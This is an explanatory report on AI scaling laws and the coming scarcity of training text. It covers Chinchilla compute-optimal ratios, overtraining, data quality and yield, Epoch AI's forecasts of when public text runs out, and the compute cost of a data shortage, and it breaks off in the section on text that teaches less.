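# Data scarcity and training-data quality in forecasts of AI scaling

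## How compute, model size and text fit together

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, and they acquire most of their ability by learning to predict existing writing. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more text with more computing power, or compute. Compute is growing much faster than the supply of human writing. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that text on the indexed web (the part that search engines cover) grows by between 0 and 10 per cent a year. Whether and when that gap matters depends on how much text a given amount of compute requires.

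A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token is about 0.8 of an English word, and 1T means a trillion tokens. The model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Loss is the model's average error in these predictions, so lower is better. An epoch is one full pass through the training text, so training for several epochs repeats the text. Compute is measured in FLOPs, which are single floating-point operations such as an addition or a multiplication.

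### From compute to tokens

Training compute depends on two quantities, the number of parameters N and the number of tokens processed D:

C = 6ND

The 6 in 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token during training. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. The formula is a close approximation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in full for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

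For a given compute budget, the formula fixes the product of N and D but not the balance between them, so a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained over 400 models to find the best balance. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest had seen too little text. The best N grew as C to the power 0.49 and the best D as C to the power 0.51, so model size and text should both grow roughly as the square root of compute.

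This finding overturned the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink over a run. The earlier team had used one schedule length for every run, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

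To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's existing model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, against Gopher's 60.0. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which divides a fixed compute budget between model size and training text to give the lowest loss.

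The amount of text now follows from the amount of compute. If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and substituting this into the compute formula gives C = 6D²/20. Solving for D:

D = √(20C/6)

For a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, 20C/6 is 3.3 × 10²⁶, and its square root is 1.8 × 10¹³, or about 18T tokens. The table gives the same calculation for other budgets.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal parameters | Compute-optimal tokens |
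|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4T |
| 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 18T |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 41T |
| 10²⁸ | 9 trillion | 183T |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 408T |

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. The run in the last row is a hundred times larger but needs only ten times the text, because the text requirement grows with the square root of compute. It needs about 400T tokens, which is close to Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the usable text on the indexed web. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text requirement grows 2.2 times a year, while the supply grows by at most 10%.

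The square-root relationship from 2022 has held up well. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds it both in the original Chinchilla data and in Farseer, a newer collection of training runs. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less secure, and is better treated as a historical starting point than as a constant. The LessWrong discussion *on ai scaling* gives an optimum of 37 for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and ratios three to six times higher for sparse mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token. (For such models, N in the compute formula counts only the active parameters.) DeepSeek's researchers also found in 2024 that better data lowers the optimal ratio. Because the text requirement grows with the square root of the ratio, replacing 20 with 40 raises it by only 41 per cent.

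### The loss formula

The ratio identifies the best split but not how much worse any other split would be. For that, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because many sentences could continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and it shrinks as the number of parameters, N, increases. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks as the number of tokens, D, increases. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink. Because the exponents are nearly equal, the best policy is to grow N and D at nearly the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute.

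However, the constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both the 20 DeepMind used and the paper's other two methods. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original authors confirmed, and rounding added to the error. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which give an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

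Putting Gopher and Chinchilla into the corrected formula shows what each term does.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Loss from limited model size, A/N^α | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text, B/D^β | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher's extra parameters lowered its loss by 0.03 compared with Chinchilla, but its smaller amount of training text raised it by almost 0.06. These small differences matter because most of the loss is irreducible, and all progress comes from reducing the small remainder. That remainder is about 0.18 for Gopher and 0.16 for Chinchilla.

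The formula is only approximate because it adds the two penalties together, which treats a shortage of text as equally harmful to large and small models. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with hundreds of training runs and found it accurate in the middle of the range but off by several per cent where model size and text were most out of balance. Adding one more exponent, applied to the sum of the two penalties, cut the error on their largest held-out runs from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. They also found that the two versions of the formula, extrapolated to frontier budgets, give optimal ratios that differ by a factor of 100. Their largest runs used about 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of 10²⁶. The lower rows of the first table are therefore extrapolated far beyond the evidence, and the formula is least reliable where text is scarce relative to model size.

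### Overtraining

Compute-optimal training gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but running the model also takes compute. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP for each token, so a smaller model uses less compute each time it runs. Developers therefore often overtrain, which means choosing a model smaller than the compute-optimal one and training it on more text.

Suppose DeepMind had overtrained Chinchilla by a factor of five, to 100 tokens per parameter, with the same compute. The model would have had 31 billion parameters instead of 70 billion and needed 3.1 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, each a change by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. By the corrected formula, loss would have risen by only 0.007, while the cost of running the model would have fallen by more than half. This trade is attractive to a company that expects to serve many users, but it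 uses up text faster.

Reasoning models and agents strengthen the incentive to overtrain, since they generate many tokens for each task. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied the case where a model attempts a problem several times and one correct answer is enough. With a fixed amount of compute for running the model, one half the size can make twice as many attempts. They fitted scaling laws to 106 small models and found that the best training ratio rose far above 20 tokens per parameter. As a check, they trained heavily overtrained models, which beat the compute-optimal ones when both used the same amount of compute to run. All the models had under a billion parameters, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size at the frontier. Using a simple model of revenues and costs, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues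 (2024) calculate in a summary of *Will we run out of data?* that overtraining by up to 100 times could maximise a developer's profit, depending on how demand responds to performance.

Developers have moved in this direction. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists 20 for Chinchilla, 214 for Llama 3 70B and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, the last two both from 2024. Larger models, such as Llama 3.1 405B with 39, tend to stay closer to the optimum because overtraining them is so expensive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of text to active parameters in downloadable models has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022, and that models from around 2025 had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. This probably exaggerates the overtraining, because many of these are mixture-of-experts models, which have a higher optimum. DeepSeek-V3 was trained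 on 400 tokens per active parameter, which is 20 times the Chinchilla ratio but perhaps two to four times the optimum in the LessWrong estimates for sparse models.

### Quality, effective data and yield

A trillion tokens of textbooks would produce a very different model from a trillion tokens of spam. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022, like the discussion so far, leave this out by assuming text of constant quality.

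There is no agreed way to measure quality directly. Accuracy, good grammar and variety all seem relevant, but none of them reliably predicts how much a model will learn. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that people's ratings of documents were of limited use for selecting good training text. Researchers have therefore settled on defining quality by results, so that one dataset is better than another if it trains a better model at equal size. Villalobos and colleagues adopt this definition but call it "fairly vague", and *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a version of it for a later stage of training.

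The definition makes quality testable. In the public benchmark DataComp-LM, participants choose the text while the organisers fix the model, the training procedure and the number of tokens, and the resulting model is scored on 53 tests. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used the same approach in *The FineWeb Datasets* to build a 15T-token collection of web text. For each version of the data, they trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, differing only in their text, and averaged the scores. Small models take less compute to train and can stand in for large ones in these comparisons. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting text, scores from 400-million-parameter models correlated at 0.84 with scores from 7-billion-parameter models, and scores from 3-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.98.

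When quality is defined by results, it depends on the tests used, so text that helps with programming may rank low on a benchmark of general knowledge. It can also depend on the compute budget, because a small, excellent dataset loses its advantage once a developer has to repeat it many times. A ranking also does not show how much better one dataset is than another, which a forecast needs.

Effective data is the amount of fresh, good text that would teach a model as much as the data actually used. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, introduced it into the loss formula to account for repeated text, replacing D, the number of tokens processed, with a smaller number D′. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, apply the same idea to quality. They multiply D by a factor that equals 1 for clean, representative text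 and falls as noise or redundancy increases. That factor is the yield, or effective data divided by tokens processed.

Suppose a developer has 5T tokens of fresh, good text and adds 5T tokens of forum posts with a yield of 0.4. The model learns as much from the posts as it would from 2T tokens of good text, so the effective data is 7T tokens and the yield of the whole mixture is 0.7. Training still takes the compute for 10T tokens, because D in C = 6ND counts every token processed.

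## Counting the world's text and forecasting when it runs out

Forecasting when text will run out requires estimates of how much usable text exists and how much of it the largest training runs will use each year. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published the best-known forecast in 2022 and changed much of its method in 2024. Their current median estimate is that a single training run will use the whole stock of public human-written text in 2028. The calculation is short enough to redo by hand, so readers can see which inputs move the date and check them against what developers have disclosed since.

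### The raw stock of text

The data stock is the number of tokens in a source before any adjustment for quality. For the indexed web, Villalobos and colleagues calculate the stock in year y as

S(y) = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

where N is the number of web pages, B the average number of bytes of plain text on a page, T the number of tokens per byte and g the yearly growth rate.

Google does not routinely publish the size of its index, so "Will we run out of data?" estimates it from search results, using a method that van den Bosch and colleagues introduced in 2016. The paper takes 100 words, from very common to very rare, and compares the share of pages that contain each word in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, with the number of results Google reports for it. If a word occurs on 1 per cent of the sample pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should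 hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Testimony in the US antitrust case against Google put the index at about 400 billion documents in 2020, well inside that range.

The other two inputs are easier to measure. The authors took them mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most open training datasets. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so a page comes to roughly 1,750 tokens. Multiplying the central values gives

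250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440T tokens

The published median is somewhat higher, at 510T, probably because the authors drew each input at random from its range and the ranges are lopsided. The same arithmetic for the 75 billion distinct addresses in Common Crawl gives 130T. (Larger figures for Common Crawl also circulate. Epoch AI's chart of dataset sizes describes the archive as hundreds of trillions of words, which probably counts repeated captures of the same page.)

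The web's growth rate is the most puzzling input. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, although people publish new pages all the time. Old pages may vanish about as fast as new ones appear, since 2 to 16 per cent of links break each year. Google may also be dropping the least useful pages to keep its index manageable, or the method of measuring the index may miss growth outside the West. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a growth rate of 0 to 10 per cent a year. The uncertainty hardly affects the forecast, because growth of 20 per cent a year instead of 10 would yield about 2.4 times as much text after ten years, and training datasets grow by that factor in one year.

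The estimate for the whole web, including text behind logins, is based on the number of internet users rather than the number of pages. Based on user statistics from large platforms, people uploaded an estimated 180T to 500T tokens in 2024. Scaling this figure by the number of internet users in every other year and adding up the years gives a total of 3,100T tokens, or about ten years of writing at the 2024 rate. This assumes that the average user has always written the same amount.

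| Source | Median stock | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130T | 100T to 260T |
| Indexed web | 510T | 130T to 2,100T |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100T | 1,900T to 5,200T |

The population-based count deliberately leaves out machine-written text, which could soon distort any count based on pages. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46T tokens a year, compared with the 51T that 10% growth would add to the indexed web. Most chatbot output never reaches a public page, but if even a modest share did, a page-based count would overstate how fast the supply of human writing is growing.

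### From raw text to effective data

Most web text is of little use for training. From two filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues estimated with 95 per cent confidence that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They then allowed for training on the same text more than once. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that training for several epochs can increase effective data by a factor of 3 to 15. Gains near the top of that range take a wasteful number of epochs, so Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at 5.

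The midpoint of 10 and 40 per cent on a multiplicative scale is 20 per cent, and the midpoint of 3 and 5 is about 3.9. Applied to the indexed web, they give

510T × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400T effective tokens

Only about 100T of the effective stock is distinct text, and the rest represents the value of training on that text again. The effective stock is close to the raw stock because the two adjustments happen to almost cancel. It falls to about 150T at the pessimistic end of both ranges and rises to about 1,000T at the optimistic end.

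Epoch AI has published two main estimates of the stock of text. Its paper puts the stock at about 400 trillion tokens when training runs catch up with it, while Villalobos and colleagues' summary gives 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Growth may explain part of the gap, since 300 trillion growing at 5 per cent a year would reach 365 trillion after four years. The remaining difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

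The filter handles quality crudely, giving every page a yield of either one (fully useful) or zero (worthless). A page with a true yield of 0.4 would count as zero if it fell below the cut, although a developer short of text might still use it. The estimate is therefore closer to the stock of good text than to all the text a model could learn from.

### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of future training datasets in two ways. The simpler one extends the historical trend. They took about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size against time. The line rises by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.9 to 3.0. Starting from the largest datasets of 2024, at around 10T tokens, the projection is

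D(y) = 10T × 2.4^(y − 2024)

This gives 58T for 2026 and 332T for 2028, and passes a quadrillion tokens (1,000T) before 2030.

Villalobos and colleagues' other projection starts from compute, because no developer would gather text it lacked the compute to train on. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla had projected the compute used in the largest training runs from its growth between 2010 and 2022, with limits on how far spending can rise. Villalobos and colleagues converted that compute into an amount of text, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The two projections agree closely until about 2030, after which the compute-based one slows.

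The final forecast is an equal mixture of the two:

F(y) = ½ × F_trend(y) + ½ × F_compute(y)

Each F is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the largest dataset in year y is below any chosen size. Mixing the distributions is like tossing a coin to decide which projection is right and then drawing a dataset size from that one. The result keeps the full uncertainty of both projections, unlike an average of their central estimates. The authors chose equal weights by judgement. They thought the trend was simpler but hard to reconcile with reasonable limits on compute.

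The median forecast is that training datasets will grow as large as the stock of available text in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal training run on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Overtraining uses up the stock of text sooner. A run overtrained fivefold needs 2.2 times as much text for the same compute. Because demand grows by about that factor each year, the stock runs out roughly a year earlier, when training runs reach about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If models were overtrained a hundredfold, each run would need ten times as much text, and Villalobos and colleagues projected that in that case the stock would be fully used by 2025.

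The date when text runs out is more certain than the size of the stock because demand is growing so quickly. Demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, or tenfold in 2.6 years, so a tenfold error in the estimated stock shifts the date by less than three years. If demand grew by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the same error would shift the date by almost six years.

### Why the first forecast failed

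In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. They assumed that high-quality data was an even mix of filtered web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Because curated collections are small, this assumption limited their estimate of the stock to about 10T tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of the total stock from 10T to about 300T because of two findings and some other changes. Carefully filtered web text trained better models than curated collections, which raised the stock of good text about fivefold. Repeating text also did less harm than they had supposed, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five. With demand growing 2.4 times a year, a supply thirty times larger lasts just under four years longer, consistent with the predicted date moving from 2024 to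 2028.

The old forecast was about right on demand. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15T tokens and Databricks trained DBRX on 12T, so developers did pass the 10T tokens of good text that were supposed to exist. They found more in a source that was already known but undervalued. This is a reason to treat the current estimate of the stock as provisional too, since better filtering or a better way of reusing text would raise it again. But another increase that large would be harder to find, because the 2024 estimate already includes the whole indexed web. Any further gain has to come from sources outside it or from getting more out of each token.

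### Testing the demand side

Few leading developers still publish the size of their datasets, but the disclosures from 2025 fit the trend. In April of that year, Alibaba reported training Qwen 3 on 36T tokens, and Meta reported about 40T for Llama 4 Scout. Llama 3 had used 15T a year earlier, so growth of 2.4 times a year would give 36T. Epoch AI's chart shows language datasets growing faster, at 3.7 times a year. That rate would give 56T, which is more than either company disclosed.

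These totals overstate how much of the stock of human text developers have used. Alibaba said that Qwen 3's data included trillions of tokens generated by its earlier models, and Meta's total included images and video. Llama 4 Scout is also unrepresentative of frontier models. It uses only 17 billion parameters on each token, so its ratio was over 2,300 tokens per active parameter, more than a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. Its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. So developers had overtrained a model a hundredfold by 2025, but the model was small and its training used about a tenth of the effective stock.

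For 2026, the evidence comes mostly from compute estimates. The highest in Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, overtaking Grok 4. The compute-optimal dataset for that budget is 56T tokens, close to the 58T that the trend predicts for 2026. The actual dataset could be smaller if much of the compute went into reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks, because that stage does not use up web text. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute figure.

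Anthropic's models suggest a much smaller demand for text. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's co-founder and chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published Anthropic's pretraining losses since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the post also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders have often overestimated the compute used for Claude.

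At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to 18T tokens, less than a third of the trend value for 2026. According to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the total also includes training after pretraining, which leaves even less compute for web text. But "most" allows for exceptions, and in the same discussion Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes estimates of training compute, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute.

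| Year | Trend projection | Disclosed or implied datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10T | 15T for Llama 3 |
| 2025 | 24T | 36T for Qwen 3, 40T for Llama 4 Scout |
| 2026 | 58T | About 56T implied for GPT-6 Astra; under 18T for most Claude models |
| 2027 | 138T | |
| 2028 | 332T | |

The implied figures for 2026 all assume 20 tokens per parameter. Fivefold overtraining, or 100 tokens per parameter, would raise the ceiling for the Claude models from 18T to 41T tokens, which is still below the trend.

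Nesov's revisions show how much a correction to compute can matter. Before the disclosure, he expected a leading model of 2027 to use 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in its initial pretraining and assumed about 120 tokens per active parameter for a sparse model. Together, these guesses imply a dataset of about 350T tokens, nearly the whole effective stock. He now guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and 60 tokens per parameter, which imply about 120T tokens, almost two-thirds less. These are one commentator's guesses about unpublished models.

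### What this implies for the date

The exhaustion date depends on how much compute the largest training runs use now and how fast that amount grows. The next table applies Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold yearly growth (90 per cent interval: four to six) to two starting points: GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute, and 10²⁶ FLOP, which most Claude models stayed below. It keeps Villalobos and colleagues' thresholds of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for compute-optimal training and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for fivefold overtraining.

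| Largest run in late 2026 | Compute-optimal training | Fivefold overtraining |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, growing fivefold a year | Early 2029 | Late 2027 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, growing fivefold a year | Late 2030 | Mid-2029 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, not growing | Never | Never |

The top row is the better guide to when any developer will first use the whole stock, because it takes only one. The original median of 2028 still looks reasonable on that row, since it falls between the compute-optimal and overtrained dates. The early end of the 80 per cent interval looks much less likely than it did. By late 2026 the largest disclosed dataset was about a tenth of the effective stock, and the largest implied by a compute estimate was about a seventh. An undisclosed run could be larger, but to use the whole stock it would have to be several times larger than any in the public record.

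According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes Anthropic's modest training runs to rapid algorithmic progress and suggests a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

Spending figures fit that account. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If this fourfold annual growth went into pretraining, the square-root rule would imply that Anthropic's datasets double each year. If the extra compute is going elsewhere, they need not grow at all. The forecast's weakest assumption is now that developers will keep putting more compute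 into single runs because that is how models have improved so far.

### Private text

The forecast covers only public text, but people do much of their writing in messages, emails and posts behind logins. Villalobos and colleagues estimated this text platform by platform. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who on average write one post and five comments a month. At 60 tokens per post and 26 per comment, this comes to about 7T tokens a year, which the authors round up to 10T. Over ten years the stock reaches 100T, a fifth of the raw indexed web. Similar calculations give 17T for Twitter and 8T for Instagram.

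The paper extends these figures to all closed platforms by dividing each one by its platform's share of web traffic. If traffic tracks the amount of text, the results should agree, but they differ by a factor of twenty. Facebook's figure implies a total of 3,000T, while the figure for Reddit, a public site included as a check, implies 140T. The paper treats their geometric mean, 760T, as accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

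Messaging apps probably hold more. Meta's apps carried about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. The authors assumed 4.5 tokens per message, which gives 165T tokens a year and a total stock of over 1,000T. They seem to have converted words to tokens the wrong way round. An average message of 5.66 words should come to about 7 tokens, which would raise the yearly figure to roughly 260T. For email, they assumed that a tenth of all messages are unique and estimated about 625T tokens.

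Adding closed platforms and messaging apps to a generous estimate of the indexed web gives about 3,000T. The extra text would delay exhaustion by only a year and a half, because demand is growing so quickly. The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because several competing companies hold the text, and using private messages would be a serious breach of privacy and a legal risk. Much of the text is also likely to be poor training material. A five-word message makes sense to someone who knows the sender and the rest of the conversation, but a model can learn little from it without that context.

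A company that owns a platform has a useful advantage over competitors. Meta, for example, included publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts in Llama 4's training data. But applying the filtering and repetition factors used for web text to all of Facebook's 100T tokens would give about 80T effective tokens, which would add only a fifth to an effective stock of 400T.

### Uneven supply by language

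The forecast adds all languages together, although they are unevenly represented. About 45 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, and one survey that Villalobos and colleagues cite puts the English share of the web at 59 per cent. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet, which tries to correct for the Western bias of such counts, puts it at around 20 per cent. If the Observatory is right, Common Crawl is missing a great deal of text in other languages, and the true stock could be up to 2.25 times larger, which would postpone exhaustion by about a year.

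A model trained mostly in one language would run out of text much sooner. Chinese has more native speakers than any other language but accounts for about 5 per cent of Common Crawl's pages, partly because much Chinese writing is in apps such as WeChat that web crawlers cannot reach. If Chinese has the same share of the indexed web, its raw stock is about 25T tokens. The same filtering factor leaves 5T tokens of good distinct text, and repetition raises this to 20T effective tokens. A compute-optimal training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use all of it, compared with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the whole web.

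Chinese developers may have been close to this limit for some time. In 2024, DeepSeek reported training its V2 model on 8.1T tokens, with about 12 per cent more Chinese than English. This implies up to 4.3T tokens of Chinese, close to the calculated limit of 5T. The match is only suggestive, because DeepSeek may have had sources outside the indexed web and may have used a looser filter.

Developers work around the shortage by mixing languages in the training data. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on text in 119 languages and dialects, and a model that has learned chemistry or programming from English text can use much of that knowledge when it answers in Chinese. Knowledge of local law, literature and everyday speech transfers less well, because little English text covers them. A shortage of text in one language therefore affects how well a model serves a particular country more than it affects general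 ability. Most smaller languages have too little text on the web to train even a small model compute-optimally.

### After the text is fully used

In the forecast, the exhaustion date is the year when the largest training run would use the entire effective stock of text. Training can continue after that date because the text remains available to every later model, but developers can no longer keep enlarging the dataset with more text of the same kind.

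Developers could then use additional compute to train larger models on the same dataset. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with 300T tokens, this would match the gains from at most another hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training before progress levelled off. They also consider paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70T words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues are more hopeful about synthetic data, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from each token. They expect such efforts to succeed because developers will spend much more on them once text becomes scarce.

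Models have already improved without visible improvement in pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 140.5, according to 机器之心. Kaplan attributes the gains to reinforcement learning. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower pretraining loss.

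Pretraining has not slowed down either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), working with Tom Cunningham at the research organisation METR, analysed figures that OpenAI had released for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, but since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If a shortage of good text were already holding OpenAI back, its loss should be levelling off. But OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they may be a poor guide to loss on ordinary prose, and the trend alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from more text, more compute or better methods.

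## What scaling laws say a shortage of text costs in compute

A developer that runs out of text can still train better models, but each improvement takes more compute. The loss formula gives an estimate of how much more, which depends on whether the developer can only make the model bigger or can also add text that improves the model less per token. The calculations below first use the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, α = 0.34 for model size and β = 0.28 for text, and then later estimates.

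### When only the model can grow

Suppose a compute-optimal run uses all the text there is. "Text" here means effective data, so any benefit from repetition is already counted. The loss above the irreducible minimum E then has two parts: a size penalty, A/N^α, and a text penalty, B/D^β. Making the model 1 per cent bigger lowers the size penalty by α per cent, and adding 1 per cent more text lowers the text penalty by β per cent. Both steps take the same extra compute, so at the best split they must lower the loss equally:

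α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α = 0.82 times the text penalty, and the total is 1.82 times the text penalty.

In a normal scale-up the developer adds both parameters and text. When compute grows by a factor s, the total penalty shrinks by a factor s^γ, where

γ = αβ/(α + β) = 0.154

Ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.154 = 0.70 of the total, or 1.28 units.

If the amount of text is fixed, the text penalty stays at 1. To reach the same total of 1.28, the size penalty has to fall from 0.82 to 0.28, so the model must be (0.82/0.28)^(1/0.34) ≈ 24 times larger. Because D has not changed, compute also grows 24 times. The same steps give the compute needed for other gains.

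| Gain, measured as a normal scale-up | Compute needed with text fixed |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.1 times |
| 5 times | 7 times |
| 10 times | 24 times |
| 20 times | 150 times |
| 30 times | 900 times |
| 40 times | 11,000 times |
| More than 50 times | Impossible |

A mild shortage of text takes little extra compute to offset, because at first almost half of the total penalty comes from limited model size, and a bigger model still removes much of that half. The extra compute needed rises steeply once most of the remaining penalty comes from limited text.

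The limit in the last row comes from letting the model grow without end. The size penalty disappears and the total falls from 1 + β/α to 1. A normal scale-up achieves the same reduction when s^γ = 1 + β/α, so the largest gain available is

s_max = (1 + β/α)^((α+β)/(αβ)) = 1.824^6.51 ≈ 50

The ceiling does not depend on A, B or E. It is the same for a developer with 1T tokens as for one with 300T, because the penalties in a compute-optimal run are always in the same ratio.

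A shortage of text also increases the compute needed to run a model after training. A normal tenfold scale-up makes the model 2.8 times larger, whereas reaching the same loss with a fixed amount of text makes it 24 times larger. The larger model takes about eight times as much compute as the other to generate each token.

Developers who overtrain have more to gain from adding parameters when text runs out. If the run that uses up the text has 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, its model is a fifth of the compute-optimal size for that text, so the size penalty is a larger share of the total. Matching the gain of a tenfold scale-up then takes only 8 times the compute, and matching that of a thirtyfold scale-up takes 32 times. But the developer has to give up the small, cheap model that was the reason for overtraining.

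### Epoch AI's toy model

Villalobos and colleagues used a similar calculation to get their hundredfold limit for training larger models on the same text. They took the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues and increased compute only by adding parameters. They estimated that reaching the limit would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

With the same constants, the ceiling formula gives 56, which becomes 100 only when rounded to the nearest power of ten. Most developers would also stop well short of the ceiling. Using 100 times the compute gives the same gain as a 19-fold scale-up, and using 1,000 times gives the same gain as a 34-fold one. The toy model is better read as offering a gain of 20 to 35 times, for 100 to 1,000 times the compute, than a gain of 100 times.

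At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300T tokens has 15 trillion parameters and takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train. Using a thousand times more compute on the same tokens would take 2.7 × 10³¹ FLOP and produce a model with 15 quadrillion parameters.

### When the extra text teaches less

Now suppose the developer can get as much text as it wants, but with a yield of q. The effective data is then qD, while compute still depends on D:

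L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β, with C = 6ND

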